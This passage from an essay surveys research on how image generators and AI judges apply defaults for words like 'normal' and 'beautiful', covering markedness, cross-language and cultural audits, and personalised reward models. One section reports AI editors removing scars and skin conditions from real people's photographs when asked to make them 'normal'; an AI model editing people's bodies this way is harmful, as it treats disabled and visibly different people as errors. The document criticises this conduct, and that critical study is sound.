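GPT-4's answers therefore did depend on what the prompt explicitly presented as good. But a request for "a normal family" includes no such statement, and we can't tell from the glubbing result which ideals a model uses without one. GPT-4 is also too old to represent current models.

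Both research groups also tested what counts as a typical member of a category. Bear and Knobe's participants rated a sweet grandmother who tells stories and knits as more prototypical than one who loves her grandchildren but sometimes gets grumpy, although they rated the grumpy one as more average. GPT-4's prototype ratings differed from its average ratings in the direction of its ideal ratings in 39 of 46 cases. In six of the eight categories, however, its prototype scores were higher than both its average and its ideal scores, so it may simply have rated prototypicality generously. The prototype score also included a question about whether the description was a "good example", which encourages high ratings.

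### What captions leave out

People tend to mention what departs from their expectations and leave out the rest. They may write "a male nurse" but just "a nurse" for a woman, or "a woman in a wheelchair" but hardly ever "a woman without a wheelchair". Linguists call this markedness, and they call the plain term "unmarked" and the term for the departure "marked".

Markedness can give an image generator a standard of normality even if no caption contains the word "normal". Suppose 80 of every 100 people in the training pictures are white and 20 are Black. Captions mention race for 5 percent of the white people and for half of the Black people. The plain caption "a person" then accompanies 76 white people and 10 Black people, so the white share of these pictures is 88 percent instead of 80. At a guidance weight of 5, the odds of a white person against a Black person become

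(80 / 20) × (0.95 / 0.5)^5 ≈ 99 to 1

although one in five people in the training pictures is Black. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because it treats "a person" and "a Black person" as unrelated captions, while a text encoder gives them similar numbers.

As Balestri recounts, Wolfe and Caliskan showed in 2022 that CLIP tended to label white and male faces simply "person" but to mark race or gender for others. They also found that image generators steered by CLIP could lighten the skin in a picture of a Black person when the prompt mentioned national identity. In 2023, Ghosh and Caliskan found that Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" most resembled light-skinned Western men and least resembled non-binary people and people from outside the West. The same year, Bianchi and colleagues reported a similar default for household objects, which tended to look North American when the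 prompt named no country.

### Four ways to ask for anybody

Balestri's own audit covers two newer commercial products, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Software classified almost all the people in both models' images as white, but Google's model mostly drew women and OpenAI's mostly drew men. The results for individual prompts vary more than these totals suggest.

| Prompt | Men, OpenAI | Men, Google | Mean age, OpenAI | Mean age, Google |
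|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% | 33.7 | 24.1 |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% | 32.9 | 25.3 |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% | 31.2 | 28.1 |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 28.5 |

Neither model drew many children or old people. The shortage of children may reflect ordinary usage, since a speaker who means a child usually says "a child". Usage explains the shortage of people over 60 less well, because English speakers readily call them "someone" or "a person".

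The gender figures depend on DeepFace, a face-analysis program. In Doh and colleagues' test, it misclassified most of the "unhappy" women, who wore no make-up. If OpenAI's model also drew women without make-up, DeepFace may have counted some of them as men, and the 99.2 percent figure for men would be too high. Such errors are unlikely to explain the whole drop to 27.5 percent for "someone".

Google's pictures had darker and more varied skin on average than OpenAI's, although the software classified none of the 1,600 people in them as Black or Asian. In OpenAI's pictures, it classified 38 people as Black and 6 as Asian. On the Monk scale, which runs from 1 for the lightest skin to 10 for the darkest, Google's pictures averaged between 4.2 and 5.1, depending on the prompt, while OpenAI's stayed around 3.5. Balestri noticed that the women often wore blush or warm-toned make-up, which makes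 skin measure as darker, so cosmetics may explain some of the difference between the two models.

None of the four prompts contained the word "normal", so the audit measures the models' default output, not the effect of the word. The Washington Post's pictures of "a normal woman" don't isolate that effect either without a matching set for "a woman". If the two sets looked alike, "normal" would have added nothing to an already narrow default.

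### A grandmother in the national parks

Defaults matter most to a user who wants something else. In *Exploring Normativity in Stable Diffusion*, Dutoit and Caramiaux (2026) asked 14 illustrators, designers and other visual professionals in Western Europe to make pictures with the model. The participants had little or no experience with image generators, so they had not yet learned to work around its defaults. They first illustrated a 30-second recording of footsteps, birds and wind, then a news story about a man in his 40s and his grandmother in her 90s who visited every US national park together.

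Dutoit and Caramiaux chose the story because illustrations rarely show a grandmother with a grandson of that age. Stable Diffusion often left the man out or made him as old as the woman. Participants suspected that the model ignored details when a prompt contained too many. But when they gave fewer details, the woman tended to have white hair, glasses and a cane. Each picture is defensible, because a woman in her 90s may well have all three, but not all women that age do.

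Participants also repeatedly saw the same layouts, viewpoints and framing, though they often struggled to describe exactly what recurred. One of them reused the same words to see what stayed constant.

Many participants gave up on parts of their idea. They used conventional phrases such as "family portrait", or dropped the original concept and worked on whatever the generator produced first. One said, "I assisted the tool, but I don't know if the tool needed it."

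Some of these failures may be unrelated to norms. A generator that follows prompts poorly can omit one of two characters regardless of who they are. The man's wrong age is better evidence of a norm, because it turns an unusual pair into an old couple, which illustrations show more often. The interviewers also asked about expressive freedom and the tool's neutrality, which may have encouraged participants to describe ordinary errors as norms. The study had only 14 participants and no second generator for comparison, so it is more useful for showing how users react to a default than for measuring how common that default is.

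### "Make this person normal"

When an image editor applies a narrow idea of "normal" to a photograph of a real person, it can remove features that person has. In tests reported in October 2026, BBC Wales gave five AI tools photographs of people with visible differences and asked them to "make this person normal". Visible differences include scars, birthmarks and skin conditions. According to Tech Times UK, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok at first removed the differences and left clothes and hair unchanged. Claude and Meta AI refused, stressing identity and representation. Gemini refused to edit a second photograph, but ChatGPT and Grok continued to make the changes.

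There were too few attempts to rank the products. The instruction also implies that something about the person is not normal, so an editor following it has to find something to change. But the instruction did not mention skin or scars. An unusual jacket or haircut could also have counted as not normal, yet the three editors changed the visible difference.

The "usual" sense of "normal" seems to support showing a face without a large scar or birthmark, because most people don't have one. Such a face is a reasonable guess for a single portrait. But around five million people in the UK, roughly one in fourteen, have a visible difference, according to the charity Changing Faces. A random group of a hundred people from the UK would include about seven of them, so a hundred portraits with no visible differences would not be representative.

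An image editor can apply the same standard when the instruction uses a different word. In July 2026, the British television presenter Katie Piper, who survived an acid attack in 2008, found that someone had uploaded her photograph to Grok and asked it to "fix her face". PinkNews' *Katie Piper calls out Grok AI* (2026) reports that people online were debating her looks. Piper shared both the original and edited pictures, and wrote that she now knew how she would look if she were "normal" according to AI and thousands of strangers. She said she was okay, but asked what such a picture would do to a teenager or someone newly injured.

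Strangers also used AI to "fix" the face of Nikki Lilly, whose appearance changed drastically after a medical condition became active when she was six. In Marie Claire UK's *I Had To Grieve My Old Appearance*, she says she waited more than a week to respond because she didn't want to give people the satisfaction of an immediate reaction. Her face was symmetrical only as a young child, before the condition became active, so an editor that makes her adult face symmetrical creates a face she never had.

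People without a visible difference can be affected too. Smith asked an image editor only to add a dog, but it also changed her face. She laughed at first but later began to see herself differently.

Refusing the word "normal" would not prevent every such edit. Rhiannon Morgan, a 30-year-old Welsh woman, has epidermolytic ichthyosis, a rare genetic condition that makes skin grow too quickly and blister easily. A photograph in her workplace newsletter showed her with smooth skin, without the redness and hard skin on her hands. Someone had reportedly used AI only to rearrange the pictures. The design company Canva said it does not automatically retouch photographs and was looking into the case. The cause was still unclear in late October. If an AI editor did remove the signs of her condition while changing the layout, it had received no request about her looks that it could have refused.

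Jaymie Thomas, co-founder of the group AI Wales, attributed the BBC results to the training material, since AI systems are more likely to reproduce patterns that appear in it often. Attempts to prevent drawing errors, such as the negative prompts that exclude "missing limbs", may also contribute. Penalising every four-fingered hand during training would likewise treat some people's bodies as errors.

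### When the prompt names a disability

Disabled people are often missing from pictures when the prompt doesn't mention disability, as they were from the full-body pictures that Thibodeau's team collected. Markedness would contribute to this, because captions that mention a disability teach the generator to associate disabled people with the marked term rather than with "a woman" or "a man".

Naming the disability brings a different problem. Dutoit and Caramiaux cite Mack, Qadri and colleagues' 2024 study of disability in image generators, *"They only care to show us the wheelchair"*, among research showing that generated pictures can perpetuate negative stereotypes of marginalised groups.

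Drawing a wheelchair is practical because it makes the disability obvious. A portrait of an accountant with epilepsy can look exactly like a portrait of any other accountant, and a user who asked for "a disabled accountant" might think the generator had ignored the request. But most disabled people don't use a wheelchair, so a generator that draws one every time leaves out most of the people the prompt describes.

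## How the words fare across languages and cultures

Researchers test image generators in three ways, and each measures something different. They can write the prompt in another language, such as "nyumba nzuri", Swahili for "a beautiful house". They can name a country in an English prompt, as in "a beautiful house in Kenya". Or they can enter only "a beautiful house" and ask people in Kenya whether they like the result.

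| Test | What changes | What a difference shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | The language of the prompt | The generator reacts to the language | Whether speakers of that language prefer the new picture |
| Named country | The place or people in the prompt | What the generator associates with the name | Whether people there would call the result beautiful |
| Judging | The people who rate the picture | Whose taste the picture suits | Which stage of the system caused the mismatch |

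Most of these audits use plain nouns, nationalities or other adjectives rather than "beautiful", "professional" or "normal", so applying their results to those three words is partly inference.

### Translating the prompt

A translated prompt is seldom exactly the same request. The Swahili word "nzuri" covers "good" and "nice" as well as "beautiful", so a generator could correctly respond to it with a plainer house than it would draw for "beautiful". Grammar can also add information. The English word "doctor" fits a man or a woman, but a German speaker has to choose between "Doktorin", for a woman, and "Doktor", which can mean either a male doctor or any doctor.

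Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, partly avoided this problem by testing 20 adjectives in prompts such as "a photo of an ambitious person". The word for "person" can refer to anybody in all nine of their languages. They also tested 150 occupations. Five multilingual generators made 100 portraits per prompt, over 1.8 million in all, and software labelled the apparent gender of each face. The bias score was

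bias = average over all prompts of |share of women − 0.5|

The score is 0 if every prompt gives an even split and 0.5 if every prompt gives only one gender. If a coin toss decided each face's gender, the score would be about 0.04, because 100 tosses rarely come out exactly even.

The generators showed a strong gender skew, which differed between languages. In one case, "doctor" and "Doktor" gave almost identical pictures from the same starting noise, except for the person's apparent gender. Gender-neutral wording did little to reduce the skew and sometimes made the pictures fit the prompt less well.

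The score doesn't record which gender is overrepresented, so a generator that drew only men for a Korean prompt and only women for the Italian version would get 0.5 for both. It also measures only gender, so it can show that "ambitious" produces a different mix of men and women in another language, but not whether the pictures reflect Korean or Italian ideas of ambition.

### When the language outweighs the meaning

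A Finnish prompt for "a German person" sets the language of the prompt against its meaning. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, used such prompts to find out which has more influence on the picture. They combined 171 national and cultural identities with 14 languages and sent the prompts to seven generators. For each picture they calculated

score = cos(e, m) − cos(e, s)

Here e is the picture's embedding, m is the average embedding of all pictures meant to show that identity, and s is the average embedding of all pictures made from prompts in that language. A positive score means the picture is closer to the other pictures of Germans, and a negative score means it is closer to the other pictures from Finnish prompts.

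Six of the seven generators had a negative average, though all the averages were small, from −0.048 to 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers also report that all but one generator had a "strong" tendency to follow the language in at least two languages. But they defined "strong" as the lowest quarter of all generator-language pairs, so about a quarter of the pairs had to qualify. The result shows which generators and languages have the problem most, but not how serious it is.

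The pictures are better evidence. Stable Diffusion drew trees in more than 68 percent of its pictures from Finnish prompts, although the prompts asked for people from all over the world and didn't mention forests. Kandinsky 3 often produced butterflies and dreamlike scenes for languages it had hardly been exposed to, including Hindi and Amharic. Nearly a quarter of the pictures Kandinsky 2.1 made from Chinese prompts had descriptions containing the word "blood".

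A text encoder trained on little Finnish may encode the fact that a prompt is in Finnish but not what the prompt means. Holtermann and colleagues tested part of this explanation by generating pictures from the encoder's intermediate output at every fourth layer. In the two generators tested, the prompt language's influence on the pictures was weak in the early layers and generally grew in later ones, though for European languages in Kandinsky 3 it weakened again towards the final layers.

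When the researchers repeated the test with "house" in seven languages, the scores correlated at 0.88 with those for people. Evaluative words might not change these defaults. If the encoder doesn't capture the meaning of "kaunis", the Finnish for "beautiful", then "kaunis talo" ("beautiful house") may produce a house in a snowy forest, just as "talo" alone might. Holtermann and colleagues did not test this, because they used no evaluative adjectives.

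### When the language makes no difference

*Where Culture Fades* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite failure in two multilingual generators, AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion. Translated prompts with a plain noun, such as "a traditional building" in Turkish, often gave culturally neutral or English-leaning pictures. AI models then classified each picture into one of 15 language regions. When the prompt also contained a cultural description, such as "Italian architecture", they classified 44 percent of AltDiffusion's pictures and 36 percent of PEA-Diffusion's correctly, both well above the figures for plain nouns.

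The generators had therefore learned something about the cultures, but their images didn't reflect it when only the language hinted at one. Shi and colleagues traced this information in PEA-Diffusion to a few internal units in one layer. When they switched those units off, correct guesses of the region fell from 36 to 8 percent, close to the 7 percent expected from picking one of 15 regions at random. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units left 33 percent correct.

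These results fit with Holtermann and colleagues' findings better than they first appear to. Both studies tested AltDiffusion, the only generator whose pictures mostly followed the prompt's meaning instead of its language. Its developers trained it to handle several languages. If such training teaches a generator to treat translations as equivalent, "nyumba nzuri" will produce much the same picture as "a beautiful house", with the same English default. A generator without such training may produce a stereotype of Swahili speakers instead.

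Neither outcome follows the user's own standard, and Shi and colleagues' test could not detect an outcome that did. The test counts a picture as a success if an AI model can identify where it comes from. A picture of an ordinary modern flat in Milan could fail even if the person who asked for it finds it beautiful.

In products that rewrite prompts, the image generator may never receive the prompt in its original language. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, sent prompts in 15 languages to three commercial systems. DALL·E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every rewritten prompt in English, while GPT Image 1.5 kept about half in other languages. If a rewriting model turns the Swahili word "nzuri" into "beautiful", the image generator will apply whatever it learned from English captions, even if its text encoder can process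 Swahili.

### Naming a country

Adding "in Kenya" to "a beautiful house" narrows the comparison to Kenyan houses but does not specify whose taste decides which ones are beautiful. The phrase could describe the house a tourist would photograph or the one a family in Nairobi would like to own.

Urman and colleagues tested what naming a country adds to a prompt. They wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", on subjects including housing, family, work, and beauty and fashion. Each prompt had a plain English version and 31 versions that named a place, in a language people speak there. The researchers then measured how much the rewritten text of each version that named a place differed in meaning from the rewritten plain version, on a scale where 0 means the same meaning. Prompts naming the United States differed least, at 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, followed by those naming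 the United Kingdom. Finnish prompts naming Finland differed most, at up to 0.47.

A large change is not necessarily a fault, since a living room in Finland may well differ from one in Texas. The comparison also mixes two changes for most countries, because the prompt gains a place name and switches language. But a second measure, which looks at the words that rewriting adds, gives clearer evidence of stereotyping:

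flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of a country, and spread is the share of prompts that receive at least one of that country's ten most distinctive words. Swiss and Nordic versions had low prevalence (15 to 22 percent) but high spread (77 to 96 percent), so most prompts received at least one of the same few words, whatever their subject.

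| Country | Typical added words |
|---|---|
| Finland | snow, pine, birch |
| Switzerland | alps, chalet, fondue |
| Saudi Arabia | desert, palm, thobe |
| Egypt | pyramid, sphinx, hieroglyph |
| Mexico | sombrero, mariachi, cactus |

Outputs for Finland included snow and pine trees even when the prompts were about advertising and politics. Finland and Switzerland, both rich European countries, had the highest flattening scores, so this kind of stereotyping is not confined to places poorly represented on the web.

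To find out whether the rewriting affected the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave original prompts and GPT Image's rewrites to two generators that don't rewrite prompts themselves. They used English prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. Flattening, measured in descriptions of the pictures, rose with rewriting from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for FLUX.2. Kangaroos became typical of the pictures for Australia, and cobblestones of those for the United Kingdom, only after rewriting. India was a partial exception because the generators already drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, though rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

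A stereotype of this kind can easily replace a country's own standard of beauty. When a generator draws a chalet for "a beautiful house in Switzerland", the chalet helps a foreigner recognise the country, but it doesn't show what the Swiss admire in a house. Someone choosing a house in Zurich already knows which country it is in, and may care more about light, quiet and a short walk to the tram.

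### When the nationality cancels the adjective

A country's name can also weaken the effect of an adjective next to it. *ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) examined pictures that an early version of Stable Diffusion made of people of 135 nationalities. Pictures of "a poor Bangladeshi person" and "a rich Bangladeshi person" looked much alike, and both resembled the default for "a Bangladeshi person". For Swiss people, "rich" and "poor" gave clearly different pictures.

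The researchers tested this more widely by comparing embeddings of the pictures. For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the default pictures were closer to the pictures for a stereotyped attribute than to the pictures for a non-stereotyped one. For nationalities from poorer parts of the world, the stereotyped and non-stereotyped pictures were also especially similar to each other, so the adjective made less difference.

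If a nationality can override "rich", it might also override "beautiful" or "professional", but the study cannot show this. Jha and colleagues kept only the 385 of 1,994 attributes that all three of their annotators thought a picture could show. They give "attractive" as an example of an attribute that is hard to show, and most annotators disagreed that "professional" was visual. This was a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it removed the words whose standards vary most. The study also used an old image generator, and all the annotators lived in the United States, although they identified with different nationalities.

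### Knowing a culture's objects and its norms

*Beyond Aesthetics*, by Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues, describes CUBE, which tests whether generators can draw things from different cultures. They need this basic ability before they can draw beautiful examples of those things. The test contains 1,000 prompts for dishes, landmarks, clothing and art from Brazil, France, India, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, Turkey and the United States. People from each country rated the pictures from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the named object and, separately, for how realistic they looked.

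Imagen 2 and SDXL, both now superseded, scored lower for countries such as Brazil, Nigeria and Turkey, especially on how well the picture matched the object. One picture of sushi got 5 for matching but 1 for realism because the fish looked like glossy plastic. These ratings show whether a generator can depict a dish accurately, but an accurate picture of a Nigerian dish may still look unappetising to Nigerians.

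Social norms are harder to recognise than objects. A beautiful plate with four koi fish would be a poor gift at a Japanese celebration, because a Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". A plate with three fish would be fine. For *NORMVIZ*, Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2026) collected 3,272 such pairs of pictures from 16 countries. The two pictures in each pair differ in the behaviour or detail that matters. The researchers told AI models the country and asked whether each picture showed something culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral. A model had to classify both pictures correctly to get credit.

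Gemini 3 Flash did best of the 21 models, getting 25.3 percent of pairs right. GPT-5.2 got 22.7 percent, and random guessing would get about 11 percent. The models did worst on regions that include India, Indonesia and Kenya. When the researchers replaced the pictures with written descriptions, GPT-5.2 rose to 45.3 percent, so a good part of the difficulty was in reading the pictures. Even with the relevant detail in words, the model still got more than half of the pairs wrong.

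These models interpret pictures rather than draw them, but developers use similar models to judge generated pictures. A model that misses the problem with four fish could score the plate highly for beauty and never flag it as a bad gift. Test scores will probably improve, because the tested models are older than today's leading ones and fine-tuning on examples raised a small open model's score from 14.9 to 27.7 percent.

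### Asking different people about the same picture

Only the judging test measures taste directly. The study in 27 countries used this kind of test, but it asked people how well pictures reflected their surroundings. This measured familiarity rather than taste, since a Greek participant could find an unfamiliar street beautiful.

Ratings can also show which people's taste an AI model's scores match most closely. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) had 19 AI models rate 31,220 photographs that 438 people had already rated. For visual appeal, 17 models gave ratings closest to those of women, 17 to those of people aged 22 to 25, and 17 to those of people with a university education. The prompts did not mention any group of people.

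The researchers calculated closeness for each group as

alignment = (similarity to the group) − (average similarity to all groups in the category)

Some group must rank first on this measure, even if the differences are tiny. Group size may also matter, because a large group's average rating contains less noise and is easier to match. The models consistently lean in the same direction, but this doesn't prove that they have learned the taste of young women with degrees.

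Telling the models whom to represent did not reliably help. In another task, naming the emotion a photograph evoked, 17 of the 19 models gave answers closest to women's by default. When prompted to answer as a man or as a woman, 17 were closest to men's answers. GPT-4o's similarity to men's answers rose by 0.04, while its similarity to women's fell by 0.07. A model given a user's gender may apply a stereotype of that gender, much as a generator does with the name of a country.

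Li and colleagues also used 11,723 artworks rated by 552 people whose nationality was recorded. Five of the seven models they tested were closest to European raters, and two were closest to raters from Oceania. They published only the closest region for each model, so it is unknown how much closer the models were to those raters than to Asian or African ones.

### Letting a community set the standard

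In all these studies, researchers chose the pictures and the questions, so participants could only rate what they were given. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri and colleagues instead worked with communities in South Asia. Jha and colleagues cite the study for identifying harmful stereotypes and an "outsiders gaze", in which pictures show a place as a foreigner would see it.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) goes further by having communities define the standard before anyone rates a picture. The participants were two Kenyan organisations, one of people with vision impairments and one of people of short stature, and an American organisation of little people. Each built a library of 400 real photographs that showed how it wanted to appear, sorted by themes such as education and employment. Three generators then made pictures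 from descriptions of 100 of these photographs.

A representative of each community rated the pictures from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a separate AI model to predict each community's ratings. The models' predictions matched the communities' ratings significantly better than standard measures did, such as how well a picture matches its prompt. About 300 ratings were enough to train a model, but the model for one community that supplied fewer was unreliable.

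The Kenyan organisation of people with vision impairments wanted braille displays to be drawn correctly. It also wanted pictures of blind students in school and blind people with careers, because many people in Kenya wrongly assume that educating blind children is pointless. Neither translating a prompt into Swahili nor adding "in Kenya" would reveal that preference.

Each community had only one rater, chosen because they had already worked with members to reach a common view. This makes the ratings more coherent, but they don't record disagreement among members.

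### How much people agree about beauty

A single default for "beautiful" would be less of a problem if people everywhere had much the same taste. The best evidence for shared taste concerns faces. In *Maxims or Myths of Beauty?* (2000), Langlois and colleagues combined many earlier studies and found wide agreement, within and across cultures, on which faces are attractive. But in *Once More: Is Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2006), Hönekopp found that private taste influenced people's ratings of faces about as much as shared taste did.

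Both findings can be true, because agreement between groups is different from agreement between individuals. If every pair of raters has a correlation of r, and two groups of n raters each average their ratings, the correlation between the two averages is

n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Two individuals whose correlation is r = 0.3 agree only weakly, but the averages of two groups of 50 correlate at 0.96 because individual differences largely cancel out.

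A correlation near 1 between two countries' average ratings still suggests that the taste raters share within each country is also shared between the countries. If raters from different countries correlated at only 0.15, against 0.3 within each country, the two averages would correlate at 0.48. However, high agreement between averages does not show that a particular user will like the face with the highest average rating.

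Agreement on faces is also weak evidence of agreement on houses, clothes or weddings. In *Stronger Shared Taste for Natural Aesthetic Domains than for Artifacts of Human Culture* (2018), Vessel and colleagues found that people agreed more about faces and landscapes than about architecture and art. This may be because everyone grows up looking at faces, which all have the same basic layout. Houses differ much more, and what people admire in them depends on climate, cost, local materials and the homes they remember. Thick walls with small windows, for example, may look pleasantly cool to someone in Seville but gloomy to someone in Bergen.

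Ideas of a beautiful wedding depend heavily on convention. A white dress suggests a bride to many Europeans, but many Hindus associate white with mourning and expect a bride to wear red. Two people with the same taste in colour could therefore still disagree about which dress is right for a beautiful wedding.

People in different countries may agree about beauty because they often watch the same films and see the same advertisements, rather than because they share a universal sense of it. In Nicaraguan communities with different access to television, Boothroyd and colleagues found that people who watched more of it tended to prefer thinner women. Generated pictures could have a similar effect. If millions of people see the same kind of "beautiful" house, later surveys may find more agreement about houses partly because of those pictures.

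### Treating a country as having one taste

A developer who learns that taste varies between countries may give each country its own default. Suppose 60 percent of people in one country prefer old houses, and 40 percent do in another country of the same size. A generator that always draws old houses pleases half of all users. Drawing old houses for the first country and modern ones for the second raises that to 60 percent. The other 40 percent in each country still get a house they like less, now with the added suggestion that it represents their culture.

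A generator that gives every Indian bride a white gown applies a foreign convention to most of them. A developer could correct this by making it always draw a red lehenga and marigold garlands, but a Christian bride in Kerala may want a white sari or gown, and another couple may want a registry office wedding. The corrected generator would be as narrow as the original but leave out a different group. Kannen and colleagues cite Qadri and colleagues' study for the same danger, that generators erase smaller cultures within or alongside a dominant one.

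Benchmarks can encourage this mistake. Yerukola and colleagues kept a pair of pictures only if at least two of the three annotators from the country agreed on how to label each one. This rule and checks on picture quality together removed about 61 percent of the candidate pairs. Like the filter on HPSv3's training data, the rule tends to remove cases people disagree on. A model could get a perfect score and still treat every Indian, Kenyan or Japanese user as holding the majority view.

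## What a system can do with an open word

Suppose someone types "a beautiful wedding" into an image generator that has no other information about them. Even knowing their country would not be enough to determine what kind of wedding to show, because neighbours may marry in a church, a temple or a registry office. The system can respond in five ways.

| Response | What the user sees | What the user has to do |
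|---|---|---|
| Most likely reading | One wedding, probably with a white dress | Nothing |
| Inferred taste | One wedding chosen to suit them | Share data about themselves |
| Lasting preference | One wedding in a style they set earlier | Set it up, and remember that it is on |
| Several readings | A few different weddings | Compare them and pick |
| Question | No picture until they answer | Work out what they want and say it |

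### The most likely wedding

The first response requires almost no work from developers, since guidance and preference training already push a generator towards one look. It also requires no effort from the user. The white dress may be the best single guess, but everyone who wanted something else has to notice the default and ask again.

Optimising harder for general taste can make even the single guess worse. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 20 variants of a prompt, generated a picture from each, and kept the variant whose picture a reward model scored highest. They repeated this for up to five rounds. Six people then compared the results in pairs, without knowing how each picture was made. Pictures from the original prompts scored 1016 Elo points and those optimised for the reward model HPSv3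 scored 959, which implies that people would prefer the original about 58 percent of the time. The optimised pictures tended towards an oversaturated "AI look".

### Guessing the user's taste

A system can look for clues in the user's data. In June 2026 Google extended a Gemini app feature that does this to all eligible US users. People who opt in can type "design my dream house" and let Gemini draw on their Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search (Sharon, 2026, *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users*). The announcement includes no test of whether people like the resulting images.

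Maerten and colleagues measured how well a model can predict one person's taste. They collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated pictures, with 15 people rating each picture, and trained a reward model called PAMELA on these and two older collections. PAMELA receives the picture, the prompt, the person's demographic details and a set of numbers learned for that person. A newcomer has no such numbers, so the system first computes a profile from 15 pictures they have rated:

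profile = Σ (rating × picture embedding) / Σ rating

It then finds the five people in the training data with the most similar profiles and blends their numbers.

The hardest test used pairs of pictures that two people ranked in opposite orders. A model that gives a picture the same score for every viewer can match only one of the two people, so it gets 50 percent. PAMELA got 61 percent for people in its training data and 55 percent for newcomers. Across all pairs, it predicted newcomers' choices correctly 66 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for HPSv3. Some of that small lead may come from training on the same kind of pictures as the test.

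In the comparison by six people, pictures optimised for the person judging scored 1065 points, and pictures optimised for one of the other five scored 1038. That gap implies a person would choose the picture made for them over one made for someone else about 54 percent of the time. All six people were in the training data, so the figure for someone new could be lower.

*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes another approach, in which a model writes out reasons for a few of the user's past choices and derives criteria for judging new pictures. A user could read and correct these reasons, which is hardly possible with a list of numbers.

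None of this helps with the user in the example, who has no history. The system could use language, location or age, but it would then be guessing the user's taste from a group's. Even a detailed history can mislead. Someone's photographs show the weddings they were invited to, which may not be the kind they would choose, and a novelist may want a wedding that a character would find beautiful.

### A preference that lasts

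Users can also state their taste once and have the system apply it from then on. In August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* introduced Gems, custom versions of the chatbot that remember instructions the user has written. Maerten and colleagues describe ViPer, a research system for pictures, in which new users comment on a set of images in their own words. A language model extracts visual attributes from the comments, and the system uses these to guide every later picture.

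A stated preference is more transparent than an inferred one, because the user wrote it and can change it. But stating it takes effort before the first picture, and people may not be able to put their taste into words. The system can also apply the preference where it doesn't belong. Someone who asked for bare white rooms while redecorating a flat may get pictures of a bare white wedding a year later and not remember why.

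### Several weddings side by side

A system that has no information about the user can show pictures of four different weddings and let them choose. The user then has to look at all four, and the company has to pay to generate them. The difficulty is making the pictures differ in more than small details, such as the position of the flowers.

One obvious way to get four different kinds of wedding is to have a language model rewrite the prompt four times. Jang, Kim and Lee (July 2026) found a serious problem with this method in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to answer A with a probability of 70 percent and B with a probability of 30 percent. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they swapped the percentages, it always answered B, so the instruction had an effect. Asked for a random whole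 number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 percent of calls. Five other families of models also gave certain numbers disproportionately often.

Yet the same model could describe the 70–30 split correctly, and when it listed many draws in a single answer, they came close to the right proportions.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a language model's choices more random, hardly helps. For some targets, the model's odds in favour of one answer were more than a million to one, and they would still be about 1,100 to one at the highest temperature OpenAI allows. Training to follow instructions seems to be largely responsible. In OLMo-2, a model whose developers published every stage of its training, the error grew at each stage after the first. Jang and colleagues point out that when training rewards one answer at a time, a model earns the most reward by repeating the best answer. Preference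 training narrows the range of pictures in the same way.

If this carries over to weddings, a rewriting model that would correctly estimate that 70 percent of weddings have a white dress may still write one into every prompt. Four calls would then give four white dresses, perhaps in different words. The remedy is to ask in one call for a list of, say, 20 kinds of wedding with a share for each, and to have a random-number program pick from the list. If a product needs a separate call for each text, varying the wording of the instruction helps somewhat. In a test with survey questions, changing the phrasing, the order of the options and the layout cut the error by 21 percent.

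A described list can still be wrong. For 100 questions from American opinion surveys, GPT-4o's descriptions differed from the real answers by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means that about a fifth of the answers were in the wrong place. Simulating respondents one at a time did much worse, with a difference of 0.46. Nobody has comparable survey data on beautiful weddings, so a developer couldn't check the list. The image generator may also fail to draw unusual entries correctly, as when Qwen-Image drew a man for "a woman mover".

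### Reward models that keep the disagreement

Variety in the prompts will not survive if a reward model then picks the same kind of picture every time. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, therefore replace the single reward model with a small set whose members disagree about as often as people do. They measure the error as the average, over many pairs of answers, of

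(share of reward models that prefer A − share of raters who prefer A)²

If 60 percent of raters prefer A, a single reward model that scores A higher has an error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Two equally weighted models that disagree have an error of 0.01, and five models, three of which score A higher, have an error of zero. Developers can use this method without identifying the raters or sorting them into groups, but they need the vote shares, which they usually reduce to the majority's choice before training.

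On four collections of text answers, sets of two to four reward models had lower error than the best possible single model that always sides with the majority. The gains levelled off at about six models. A system could show one answer from each member of the set, choose the member that fits a user's stated preference, or pick a member at random for each request. Halpern and colleagues recommend picking at random for creative work, including image generation, but they tested the method only on text.

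*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a single model that returns a spread of scores for each answer instead of one number. The spread more often has several peaks when human raters disagree. A system could use such a model to detect when a request is contested enough to justify showing several pictures.

### Measuring the variety

To find out whether a set of pictures is varied enough, an auditor can sort them into kinds and compare their shares with a target. Jang and colleagues used the total-variation distance for this:

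distance = ½ × Σ |output share − target share|

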